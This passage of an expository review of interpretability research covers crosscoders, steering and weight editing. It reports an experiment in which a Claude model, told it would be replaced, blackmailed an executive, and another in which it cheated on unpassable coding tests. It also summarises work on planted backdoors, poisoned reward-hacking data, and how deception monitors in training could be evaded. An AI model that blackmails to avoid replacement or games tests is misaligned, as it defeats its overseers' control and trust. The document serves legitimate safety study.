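Training with BatchTopK removes both incentives. It doesn't penalise the length of a direction, so a weak contribution to the base model can remain. It also limits the number of active features, so splitting a shared concept uses two of the available places instead of one. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer apparent chat-only features, but most of them passed the test. When the team compared its 3,176 most chat-specific features with the 3,176 from the L1 version, more of the BatchTopK features were genuine at every cut-off they tried. The remaining features were also easier to interpret. Some responded to false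 information from the user, others to personal questions addressed to the model, and several to different reasons for refusing.

The comparison of lengths is therefore usable with BatchTopK, where it correlated at 0.73 and 0.87 with the two ratios. With an L1 penalty, it should be checked with latent scaling. The team found similar effects in Llama 3 models and in a crosscoder that other researchers trained.

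Even when a difference between two models is real, its cause may be unclear. In a comparison of open models from different developers, Anthropic found an "American exceptionalism" feature in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that was missing from the Chinese model it was compared with. Anthropic also found that only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Either difference could have resulted from a deliberate decision or an accident of the training data.

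### Concepts forming during pretraining

Crosscoders can also compare more than two checkpoints. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used them to follow how three models with a billion parameters each learned to match verbs to their subjects, as in "the students are". Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. OLMo's accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but activations in its middle layers kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion. Tests of the model's answers alone would not have shown this later change.

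To find out which features mattered at each stage, the team estimated how much deleting a feature at checkpoint c would shift the model's preference from the correct verb to the wrong one. With E_c as that shift, measured in log-probabilities, the share of checkpoint c is

|E_c| / (|E₁| + |E₂| + |E₃|)

The strength of a crosscoder feature is the same at every checkpoint, so a difference in these shares must come from the feature's direction or from how later layers use it. Few other measures can detect a change in use. The shares don't reflect the size of the effects, since effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give the same shares as effects of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.007. Bayazit and colleagues therefore labelled only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint.

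| Feature in Pythia | Share at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| The word "man", alone or inside other words | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for word fragments tended to fade as features for grammatical categories took over. Development wasn't always orderly, and the share of the feature for "man" almost vanished before coming back. However, the crosscoders used an L1 penalty, which can cause complete shrinkage, where a feature has a length of zero at a checkpoint even though the concept is weakly present. Concepts may therefore seem to have emerged more suddenly than they did.

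### Narrow fine-tuning

A crosscoder uses most of its features to represent what the two models have in common, because one shared feature improves both reconstructions. This is a problem when fine-tuning has changed only one small thing. If the change accounts for 0.5% of the variance in the new model's activations, a crosscoder that has no feature for it can still explain 99.5%.

*Delta-Crosscoder* compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on matched inputs. It adds a loss term that favours directions that change between the two versions, and it modifies the BatchTopK rule. In models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, the method found features that caused the new behaviour after researchers trained the models on invented facts, taught them to hide a secret word, or made them broadly misaligned. It did much better than the baselines.

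These models may be unusually easy cases. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that one can often recognise the subject of narrow fine-tuning without a dictionary, using only the change that fine-tuning makes to the model's activations on the first few tokens of random text. Adding that change to the model's activations makes it write text resembling the fine-tuning data. Real post-training mixes many kinds of data and may not leave such an obvious trace. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared models with the same planted quirk, such as a preference for Italian food, and found that the training method strongly affected how easily interpretability tools revealed it.

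Comparing neurons avoids some of these difficulties, because every neuron in a fine-tuned model has an obvious counterpart in the base model, and no dictionary has to fit both. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared the two versions of each neuron in models with hidden backdoors, broad misalignment, or traits acquired through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had already learned in pretraining. This agrees with the refusal study, although Shone and Dunlap used a different unit of analysis and models with deliberately planted behaviours. They also built auditing methods that find the trained behaviour from the weights, without a prompt that triggers it.

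### Limiting drift

If most fine-tuning reuses old features, a developer might try to protect the ones that matter. The usual reason is to prevent catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses its ability to do an old task as it learns a new one. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard defence, estimates how important each weight was for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. In Ning and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with a weak penalty still lost about 10% of its score on each task, on average, by the end of a sequence of tasks. A penalty strong enough to prevent this made the model much worse at learning new tasks.

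They think this is partly because each weight serves many concepts, and they propose protecting SAE features instead. Training minimises the loss on the new task, subject to two limits on mean drift:

dᵢ ≤ ε_s for each feature to preserve

dᵢ ≥ ε_p mᵢ for each feature the task uses

Here mᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the new task uses feature i. Without the second limit, a model could satisfy the first by learning nothing. In practice, training adds a penalty equal to the square of any violation. With a limit of 0.1, for example, a drift of 0.3 adds 0.2² = 0.04, and a drift of 0.05 adds nothing.

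One version of the method stores 200 text sequences from each earlier task and keeps every feature stable on them. It compares readings before the threshold is applied, which avoids the exaggerated drift described earlier. Another version stores no old data and keeps every feature stable unless the new task uses it. This version needs 197 kilobytes per task, compared with 6.5 gigabytes for EWC.

In tests on Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B, the first version matched or beat a more resource-intensive method that also uses SAE features. The second version had the highest average score among methods that keep no old data and add no parameters for each task, but for Gemma on one of the two benchmarks, its lead over EWC was within the variation between seeds. The evidence for the explanation is clearer. Protecting weights for one task restricted the features of other tasks 91–96% as much as those of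 the intended task, while protecting SAE features restricted them 43–61% as much.

Keeping features stable could also help old probes and labels stay valid, but only on text similar to the text used to measure drift. The version without old data measures drift only on the new task, so a feature could still change on other text. Neither version prevents later layers from using a stable feature differently.

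### Tracing a change to its training examples

When a change is unwelcome, the developer needs to know which data caused it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied a fault in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. After preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected responses, it complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

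Goodfire took prompts where the checkpoint before this training stage refused and the later one complied. It ran both responses through the earlier checkpoint, averaged the activations over each response, and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful response's to get a behaviour vector. Because the same checkpoint processes both responses, drift between checkpoints doesn't distort the result. For each training pair, Goodfire also subtracted the rejected response's activations from the accepted one's, then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the behaviour vector.

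Suppose the behaviour's vector is (2, 1). A pair that rewards harmful compliance might have the vector (4, 2), which has a similarity of 1 to the behaviour's vector. A pair that rewards refusal might have (−2, −1), with a similarity of −1, and one that rewards only longer answers might have (−1, 2), with a similarity of 0. In the real data, most of the top-ranked pairs had a crude or offensive request, an accepted response that complied and a rejected response that refused.

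Goodfire retrained the model to test whether the highest-ranked pairs caused the harmful behaviour. Removing the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, with no loss on three other benchmarks. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs reduced it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the responses, and removing the data from the worst four reduced the behaviour by 84%. Ranking the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for a language model that judged each pair. Both of the more expensive methods did better when Goodfire removed only a small number of pairs.

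This requires someone to have noticed the fault first. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* tries to predict changes before training. It measures whether the accepted or the rejected responses activate each group of features more strongly in the model before training, and assumes that training will strengthen the groups that the accepted responses activate more. To exclude noise, Goodfire splits the data in half and checks that the difference has the same sign in both halves. The method can predict changes only in features the model already has, which is a smaller limitation if fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features.

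In September 2026, Ai2 (2026) described how Goodfire had applied this to Olmo 3, whose data, checkpoints and training recipes are all public. Preference training had improved the model's general abilities but made it more willing to comply with harmful requests presented as fiction or hypothetical scenarios. Goodfire traced part of this to individual preference pairs and tested targeted corrections. It also found that the model had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change that developers would be unlikely to test for.

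Ranking examples one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them, and more accurate probes would not fix this. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of reward hacking, all with a system prompt saying that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned responses about 7% of the time, much like a model that had not been fine-tuned. When they added clean examples with a normal prompt, so that only 20% of the data were poisoned, the rate under the grading-script prompt rose to 16%. They suggest that the clean examples taught the model to associate the bad behaviour with that prompt instead of with the task. An auditor who examined either set alone could have judged it safe, because the increase came from the combination.

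Companies increasingly want to catch such changes during training. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards present-day safety work partly to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens in training. In November 2026, Goodfire agreed to monitor training runs at OpenAI. But if training penalised a high reading for "deception", it could lower the reading either by making the model less deceptive or by moving the concept to a direction the monitor does not read.

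## Changing behaviour by editing activations

Engineers can use steering to weaken or remove an unwanted concept without retraining the model, because steering acts while the model runs. They can also use it to strengthen a concept that is too weak, or to test whether a concept affects behaviour.

### Adding, removing and clamping

The simplest operation adds a multiple of a concept's direction v to the activation h, usually at one layer and at every token:

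h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept, and a negative one weakens it. Directional ablation removes everything the activation contains along a direction v of length 1:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Clamping sets an SAE feature to a chosen strength c. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, encode the activation, replace the feature's strength z_f with c, decode the result, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to rebuild. Decoding only adds up feature directions, so with d_f as the feature's direction, the whole procedure comes to

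h′ = h + (c − z_f)d_f

For example, suppose "formal" has the direction (1, 0), "polite" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (2, 1). The reading for each concept is the dot product of the activation and that concept's direction.

| Operation on "formal" | New activation | "Formal" reading | "Polite" reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Add 3v | (5, 1) | 5 | 3.8 |
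| Remove v | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Clamp to 4 | (4, 1) | 4 | 3.2 |

Each unit of change along the "formal" direction changes the "polite" reading by 0.6, the dot product of the two directions. Adding and clamping can also have opposite effects on other text. If a sentence's "formal" reading is already 5, adding 3v raises it to 8, while clamping it to 4 lowers it.

Overlap explains only a small part of the side effects in real models. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the coupling. The effects were often asymmetric, with steering towards one behaviour amplifying a second, while steering towards the second suppressed the first. The dot product of two vectors is the same in either order, so overlap alone can't produce this asymmetry,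 and later layers must be contributing. The study also found that side effects can be predicted by other means, and it offers a method for ranking the likely ones before deployment.

### Where the directions come from

Steering can use the same directions as detection: a difference between average activations (the "difference of means", as in persona vectors), the weights of a linear probe, or the direction of a chosen SAE feature.

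Researchers can also train a direction v. They keep the model's weights fixed and adjust v until adding it to the activations makes a set of example responses more probable. This training adjusts a few thousand numbers instead of billions of weights.

### How steering compares with prompting

Anyone who wants a model to write about baseball can ask it to, so *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning. It used 500 concepts from a public list of SAE feature labels for Google's Gemma 2 models, with 72 responses that contained each concept and 72 that did not.

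In the detection test, each method had to pick out new texts that contained the concept. Some of the other texts were deliberately difficult, using a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, each method had to work the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A judging model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and combined these into

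score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. So if steering makes the model talk about baseball throughout its answer without addressing the question, the answer scores 0.

The table gives averages over two layers in each of two models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 9 billion. The detection scores are AUC values, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

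| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added matrices) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
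| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Simple directions detected concepts very well, but prompting was much better at steering. The gap grew with model size, because prompting's average score rose from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one while the difference-of-means score stayed at about 0.24. The comparison favours prompting, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out, because developers had trained these models to follow instructions, but that matters little to an engineer who only wants the result.

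The probe was nearly the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. Choosing sparse autoencoder (SAE) features by how well they detected a concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

### Why a good detector may be a poor control

Some features mainly respond to what the model has read, while others mainly affect what it writes next. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) calls these input features and output features. One input feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary". Strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Moderately strengthening an output feature for "hair" in layer 22 produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair, while strengthening it a lot produced endless repetitions of "hair". Few features scored high on both roles.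 Input features were most common in the first half of the network and output features in the last third.

Two features that look alike can affect a model's behaviour differently. In May 2026, Anthropic described two features that both activated on the word "green" and favoured green-related words in the output. When asked what colour grass is, the model still answered "Green" after researchers suppressed the first feature, but answered "Red" after they suppressed the second.

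Their connections to later features explained the difference. The first feature connected to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, while the second connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". This suggested that the first feature would matter for questions about codes. When the researchers suppressed the first feature and asked for the hex value of green, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

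To test the idea more widely, Anthropic made ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the right one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that activated each feature, 0.381 when it also saw each feature's connections to later parts of the model, and 0.355 when it saw the output words each feature favoured as well. The gain is modest, the sample is tiny, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, but the result suggests that someone choosing a feature to edit should look at what it affects later in the model as well as what activates it.

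Some features have no single effect on a model's output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "value-like" features, which are tied to fixed information such as the country a city is in, from "pointer-like" features, which help carry out an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. A copying feature might help produce "apple" in one prompt and "chair" in another, depending on which word the model is copying.

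The team removed the same feature in many contexts and compared how the scores for the next token changed, using three types of SAE at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Removing function features mostly had scattered effects. The effects of removing concept features were more orderly but usually spread over several directions, and few features of either kind had one consistent effect. A feature can therefore be accurately labelled and influence the output, yet still be an unreliable way to steer the model.

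### Choosing better features and imitating prompts

If SAE steering does poorly partly because the wrong features are selected, selecting better ones should help. Arad and colleagues strengthened each feature in a single run on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checked whether the words associated with its direction became likely. They discarded features that scored low. With the strictest threshold, SAE steering on the 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580.

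Only part of this improvement came from the filter. Their own SAE steering already scored 0.293 and 0.387 without it, so most of the gain at layer 31 came from other differences in procedure. The filter also drops features instead of improving them, so the higher average covers only concepts whose features pass.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether AxBench underrated SAEs by relying on poor feature labels. They matched SAE features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several of the site's forums, steering then came close to LoRA's score, though it was still worse than prompting. This is good evidence that AxBench did underrate SAEs, but only for concepts that have a well-matched SAE feature. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found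 that taking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour was not the best choice, and suggests including related features that feature splitting has separated.

Another approach copies what a prompt does to the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran models on the same response with and without a steering instruction and subtracted the activations. The instruction changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained a direction v together with a small probe that sets the strength at each token:

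h′ = h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · v

If w·h + b is 3 at one token and −1 at the next, the method adds 3αv at the first token and nothing at the second. It did better than earlier steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

### Side effects

AxBench can't show whether such a method is better overall, because it scores text only for the concept, relevance and fluency. A steered model could get worse at mathematics without its score falling. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on general knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. They also varied the strength of each method, because any method can look safe at a weak setting and effective at a strong one.

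On both Gemma 2 models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. On the larger model, one version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of a possible 2, but worsened the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. Trained directions tended to balance the two better than directions calculated from averages. When the prompts were in languages other than English, the concept often still appeared, but the answers became less relevant and less fluent.

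How much steering harms a model's general performance also depends on when the method intervenes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. One method lowered the model's score by 16 points, while another kept it within about 3 points of the unsteered model's score. The first method was supposed to correct only tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary between honest and dishonest text. Neutral tokens also fell on that side, so the method kept altering answers that had nothing wrong with them.

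Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. Researchers can use it to test whether a particular internal concept influences what a model does, which they cannot do by prompting.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used steering in this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, about characters who felt that emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, to reduce accidental differences. They do not claim that the model feels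 any of these emotions.

In one test, the model acted as a company's email assistant. It learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. This rose to 72% when the "desperate" vector was added at 5% of the typical length of the residual stream, and to 66% when the "calm" vector was subtracted at the same strength. Adding "calm" or subtracting "desperate" reduced the rate to 0%. The team used an earlier snapshot of the model because the final version was so aware of being tested that it did not resort to blackmail here.

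The same vectors affected cheating on seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As the strength of the "desperate" vector went from −0.1 to +0.1, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text, so someone reading the transcript could not have identified the cause.

These interventions are strong evidence that the vectors can influence behaviour, but the effects were not always simple. Adding a little anger made blackmail more common, but adding more made it less common. At high strength, the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead of blackmailing the executive. A developer who looked only at the blackmail rate would have mistaken this for an improvement. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations.

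Adding the "calm" vector reduced both blackmail and cheating, but it also made the model more sycophantic. Subtracting it made the model harsher. The "loving" vector had a similar trade-off. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed, while the model with added "loving" encouraged the belief.

### Correcting a classifier that relied on gender

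Engineers sometimes need to remove a concept that a model has wrongly learned to rely on. For example, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) experimented on a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. Every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every training example right by using gender, and nothing in the labels showed that this was a mistake.

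They built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and corrected it with a method called SHIFT. First, they estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy. With m as a measure of performance and aᵢ as the feature's strength, the effect of deleting it is roughly

effect ≈ −aᵢ × ∂m/∂aᵢ

If a feature has a strength of 3 and m rises by 0.2 for each unit of strength, deleting the feature should lower m by about 0.6. The actual method averages this slope over ten points between the feature's strength and zero, which is more accurate when the slope changes.

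This produced a circuit of 67 features. A person then examined the text that activated each feature and the words whose probabilities changed most when the feature was deleted, and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. The team set those 55 features to zero whenever the classifier ran.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. "Gender accuracy" is the classifier's accuracy when its answers are scored against the person's gender instead of their profession, and should be close to 50%.

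| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After deleting 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After deletion and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Most of the improvement came from deleting the gender features, without any retraining. The optional last step retrained the classifier on only the original biased examples. With the gender features gone, the classifier learned to use the remaining features better and did not return to relying on gender. The final classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data, which SHIFT never used. The method did require SAEs, which take a lot of compute to train but only need to be trained once for each language model.

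The person's judgements also worked better than a simple automatic rule. When the team used the balanced data to find and delete the 55 features in the circuit that contributed most to gender accuracy, overall profession accuracy was the same, but accuracy in the worst group was only 62.9%. Deleting 55 "neurons" chosen in the same way left gender accuracy at 73.2%. This result has little bearing on more recent work on interpreting neurons, because Marks and colleagues used "neurons" to mean individual coordinates of the residual stream and of the vectors that layers add to it, not hidden units in the MLPs.

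SHIFT succeeded partly because the problem was easy to recognise. The language model was small, the task had two possible answers, and a person could tell that words associated with women should not decide someone's profession. It would be harder to judge thousands of features in a larger model, or to decide whether a feature for "hospital" is a legitimate clue. The SAEs also left 1–15% of the variance unexplained, and nobody can inspect that part for signs of gender, but the low gender accuracy after deletion shows that little of the problem remained in this case.

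### Switching the edit off

These edits last only while the software applies them. If an engineer stops deleting the 55 features and has not trained the classifier further, it goes back to relying on gender. In a chatbot, an edit can affect replies after it stops, because the text the model wrote while the software was adding the "calm" vector stays in the conversation.

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is easy to test and undo, and a developer can apply it to only some requests. But anyone who copies the weights without the steering code gets the unedited model. The simplest edit adds the same vector αv at every token. This is equivalent to adding a constant to the layer's output, so an engineer can make the edit permanent by storing that constant with the model's weights.

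## Correcting facts by editing weights

Storing a constant with the weights changes the model's behaviour on every text. Correcting one fact requires a change that takes effect only when the text is about that fact's subject. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, worked out how to calculate such a change to a single weight matrix. Most later methods build on their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

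### An MLP layer as a memory

An MLP's output is Wk, where k is the list of its neurons' activations and W is the matrix whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory. When the model reads the last token of a subject's name, such as "Needle" in "Space Needle", the activations k act as a key. The output v = Wk is the value stored under that key, a vector that adds facts about the Space Needle to the residual stream.

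They chose this place in the network using causal tracing, a form of patching that takes three runs. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one saved activation. The effect of that activation is

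effect = P("Seattle", noise, one activation restored) − P("Seattle", noise)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points. The peak effect at that token was 6.6 points for MLP outputs and 1.6 points for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes its name, and that attention later copies these facts to the position where the model predicts the answer.

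### Deriving the ROME update

ROME looks for a new matrix W′ that returns a new value v* for the key k and otherwise stays as close as possible to the old memory. If the columns of K are the keys already stored, and the columns of V are their values, the task is to minimise

‖W′K − V‖²  subject to  W′k = v*

ROME assumes that W is already the best fit to the stored pairs. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero then gives WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. The condition on k adds one term to this equation, with an unknown vector Λ (a Lagrange multiplier):

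W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ. Since C is symmetric, W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. For W′ to return v* for k, Λ must equal (v* − Wk)/(kᵀC⁻¹k), so the update is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The edit has to change the output for key k by v* − Wk. For any other key q, it changes the output by the same vector multiplied by kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k.

Suppose the first number in the output stands for Seattle and the second for Paris, and that W and C are both the 2-by-2 identity matrix. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), so its value is (1, 0), or Seattle. To change its location to Paris, an engineer sets v* to (0, 1). The value must change by (−1, 1), and kᵀC⁻¹k is 1. The update therefore adds a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which gives W′ the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

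| Subject | Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Eiffel Tower | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Another Seattle landmark | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The Eiffel Tower's key is at right angles to the edited key, so the edit doesn't change its output. The other landmark's key overlaps with the edited key, so the edit changes that landmark's output to Paris too.

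In a real model, C reduces such damage in the directions that stored keys use most. If k is (1, 1), q is (0, 1) and C is the identity, the output for q changes by half the intended amount. If stored keys use the second direction more heavily, so that C is diagonal with entries 1 and 9, the output for q changes by only a tenth of the intended amount.

Nobody can list every key a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. To compute k, they placed the subject after each of 50 short random openings and averaged its activations. They found v* by gradient descent on the vector, keeping the model's weights fixed. They optimized the vector so that inserting it as the MLP's output made the model predict "Paris" but left the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" nearly unchanged.

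### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. According to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023), its developers demonstrated it on up to 10,000 facts. MEMIT replaces ROME's exact condition with a compromise. If K₁ and V₁ contain the new keys and values, and K₀ contains the keys to preserve, MEMIT finds the change Δ that minimises

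‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − WK₀‖²

The solution is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In the Space Needle example, with K₀K₀ᵀ equal to the identity, this moves the output only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). Giving the first error more weight moves the output further. ROME is the limiting case, where the new fact has to fit exactly.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, took the opposite limit, in which the outputs for stored keys must not change at all. They calculate a projection matrix P that removes every direction the stored keys use. Since PK₀ = 0,

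(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

If the only stored key is (0, 1), P keeps the first coordinate and deletes the second. An engineer can then change the output for (0.8, 0.6) through its first coordinate without affecting (0, 1). If the stored keys used both directions, P would be zero and no edit would be possible. Stored keys in real models use nearly every direction at least slightly, so AlphaEdit treats a direction as free if the keys use it little enough. It measures this use by the direction's eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ, which must be at most 0.01, and estimates K₀K₀ᵀ from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts. The protection is therefore approximate, and it may not cover facts whose keys differ from those in the sample.

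### The original scores

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements. In the table, the "new fact" score is the percentage of edits after which the false answer is more probable than the true one. The paraphrase score is the same percentage when the prompt is reworded. The neighbour score is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer is still more probable. The MEMIT and AlphaEdit rows come from Fang and colleagues, who made 2,000 edits in successive batches of 100.

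| Method and model | New fact | Paraphrases | Neighbours | Neighbours before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer, GPT-2 XL, one fact | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 78.1 |
| ROME, GPT-2 XL, one fact | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 78.1 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B, 2,000 facts | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 89.5 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B, 2,000 facts | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 89.5 |

A model that assigned probabilities at random would score about 50 in every column, so MEMIT had nearly broken Llama 3. Even a score of 100 shows only that one answer has become more probable than another, and the model could still write something else.

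### When edited models answer freely

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether edited models could answer real questions. They took 19,249 questions from three popular question-answering datasets, selected those that a model got wrong, and edited in the correct answers one at a time. Averaged across six editing methods, Llama-2-7b-chat then answered only 38.5% correctly, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. This average understates how well ROME and MEMIT did (58.5% and 55.2%), because two methods that store corrections outside the original weights did much worse.

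Part of the gap comes from teacher forcing, a test procedure that gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer at every step. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model would start with "Albert". Under teacher forcing, it can still predict "Conrad" after "Wilhelm" and "Röntgen" after "Wilhelm Conrad", and so score two out of three. In real use, the model would continue from "Albert", and the user would see that answer.

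The usual tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid more errors. In a controlled comparison on Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 95.4% with the cut-off and 47.8% when the model ended its own output. Adding an instruction before the question narrowed the gap, to 78.3% with the cut-off and 55.6% without it. Edited models often gave the right answer and then added something wrong. One correctly replied "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

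Some newer studies have adopted the stricter procedure. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, uses free generation as a core measure.

### Facts that should change too

If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model's answers about its country and the currency visitors use there should change to France and the euro. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for such consequences, along with a benchmark called RippleEdits. The benchmark covers logical consequences, two-step questions, and other names for the same subject. It also checks that facts the edit shouldn't affect stay the same. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edited models did worst on the two-step questions, and performance fell in other tests as the number of steps increased.

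Edited models still have trouble reasoning from the new fact. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly names a country's new prime minister after an edit but fails when asked which party the prime minister leads. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that several editing methods had high success rates on the edited fact but much lower accuracy on multi-step questions. The gap was wider in smaller models.

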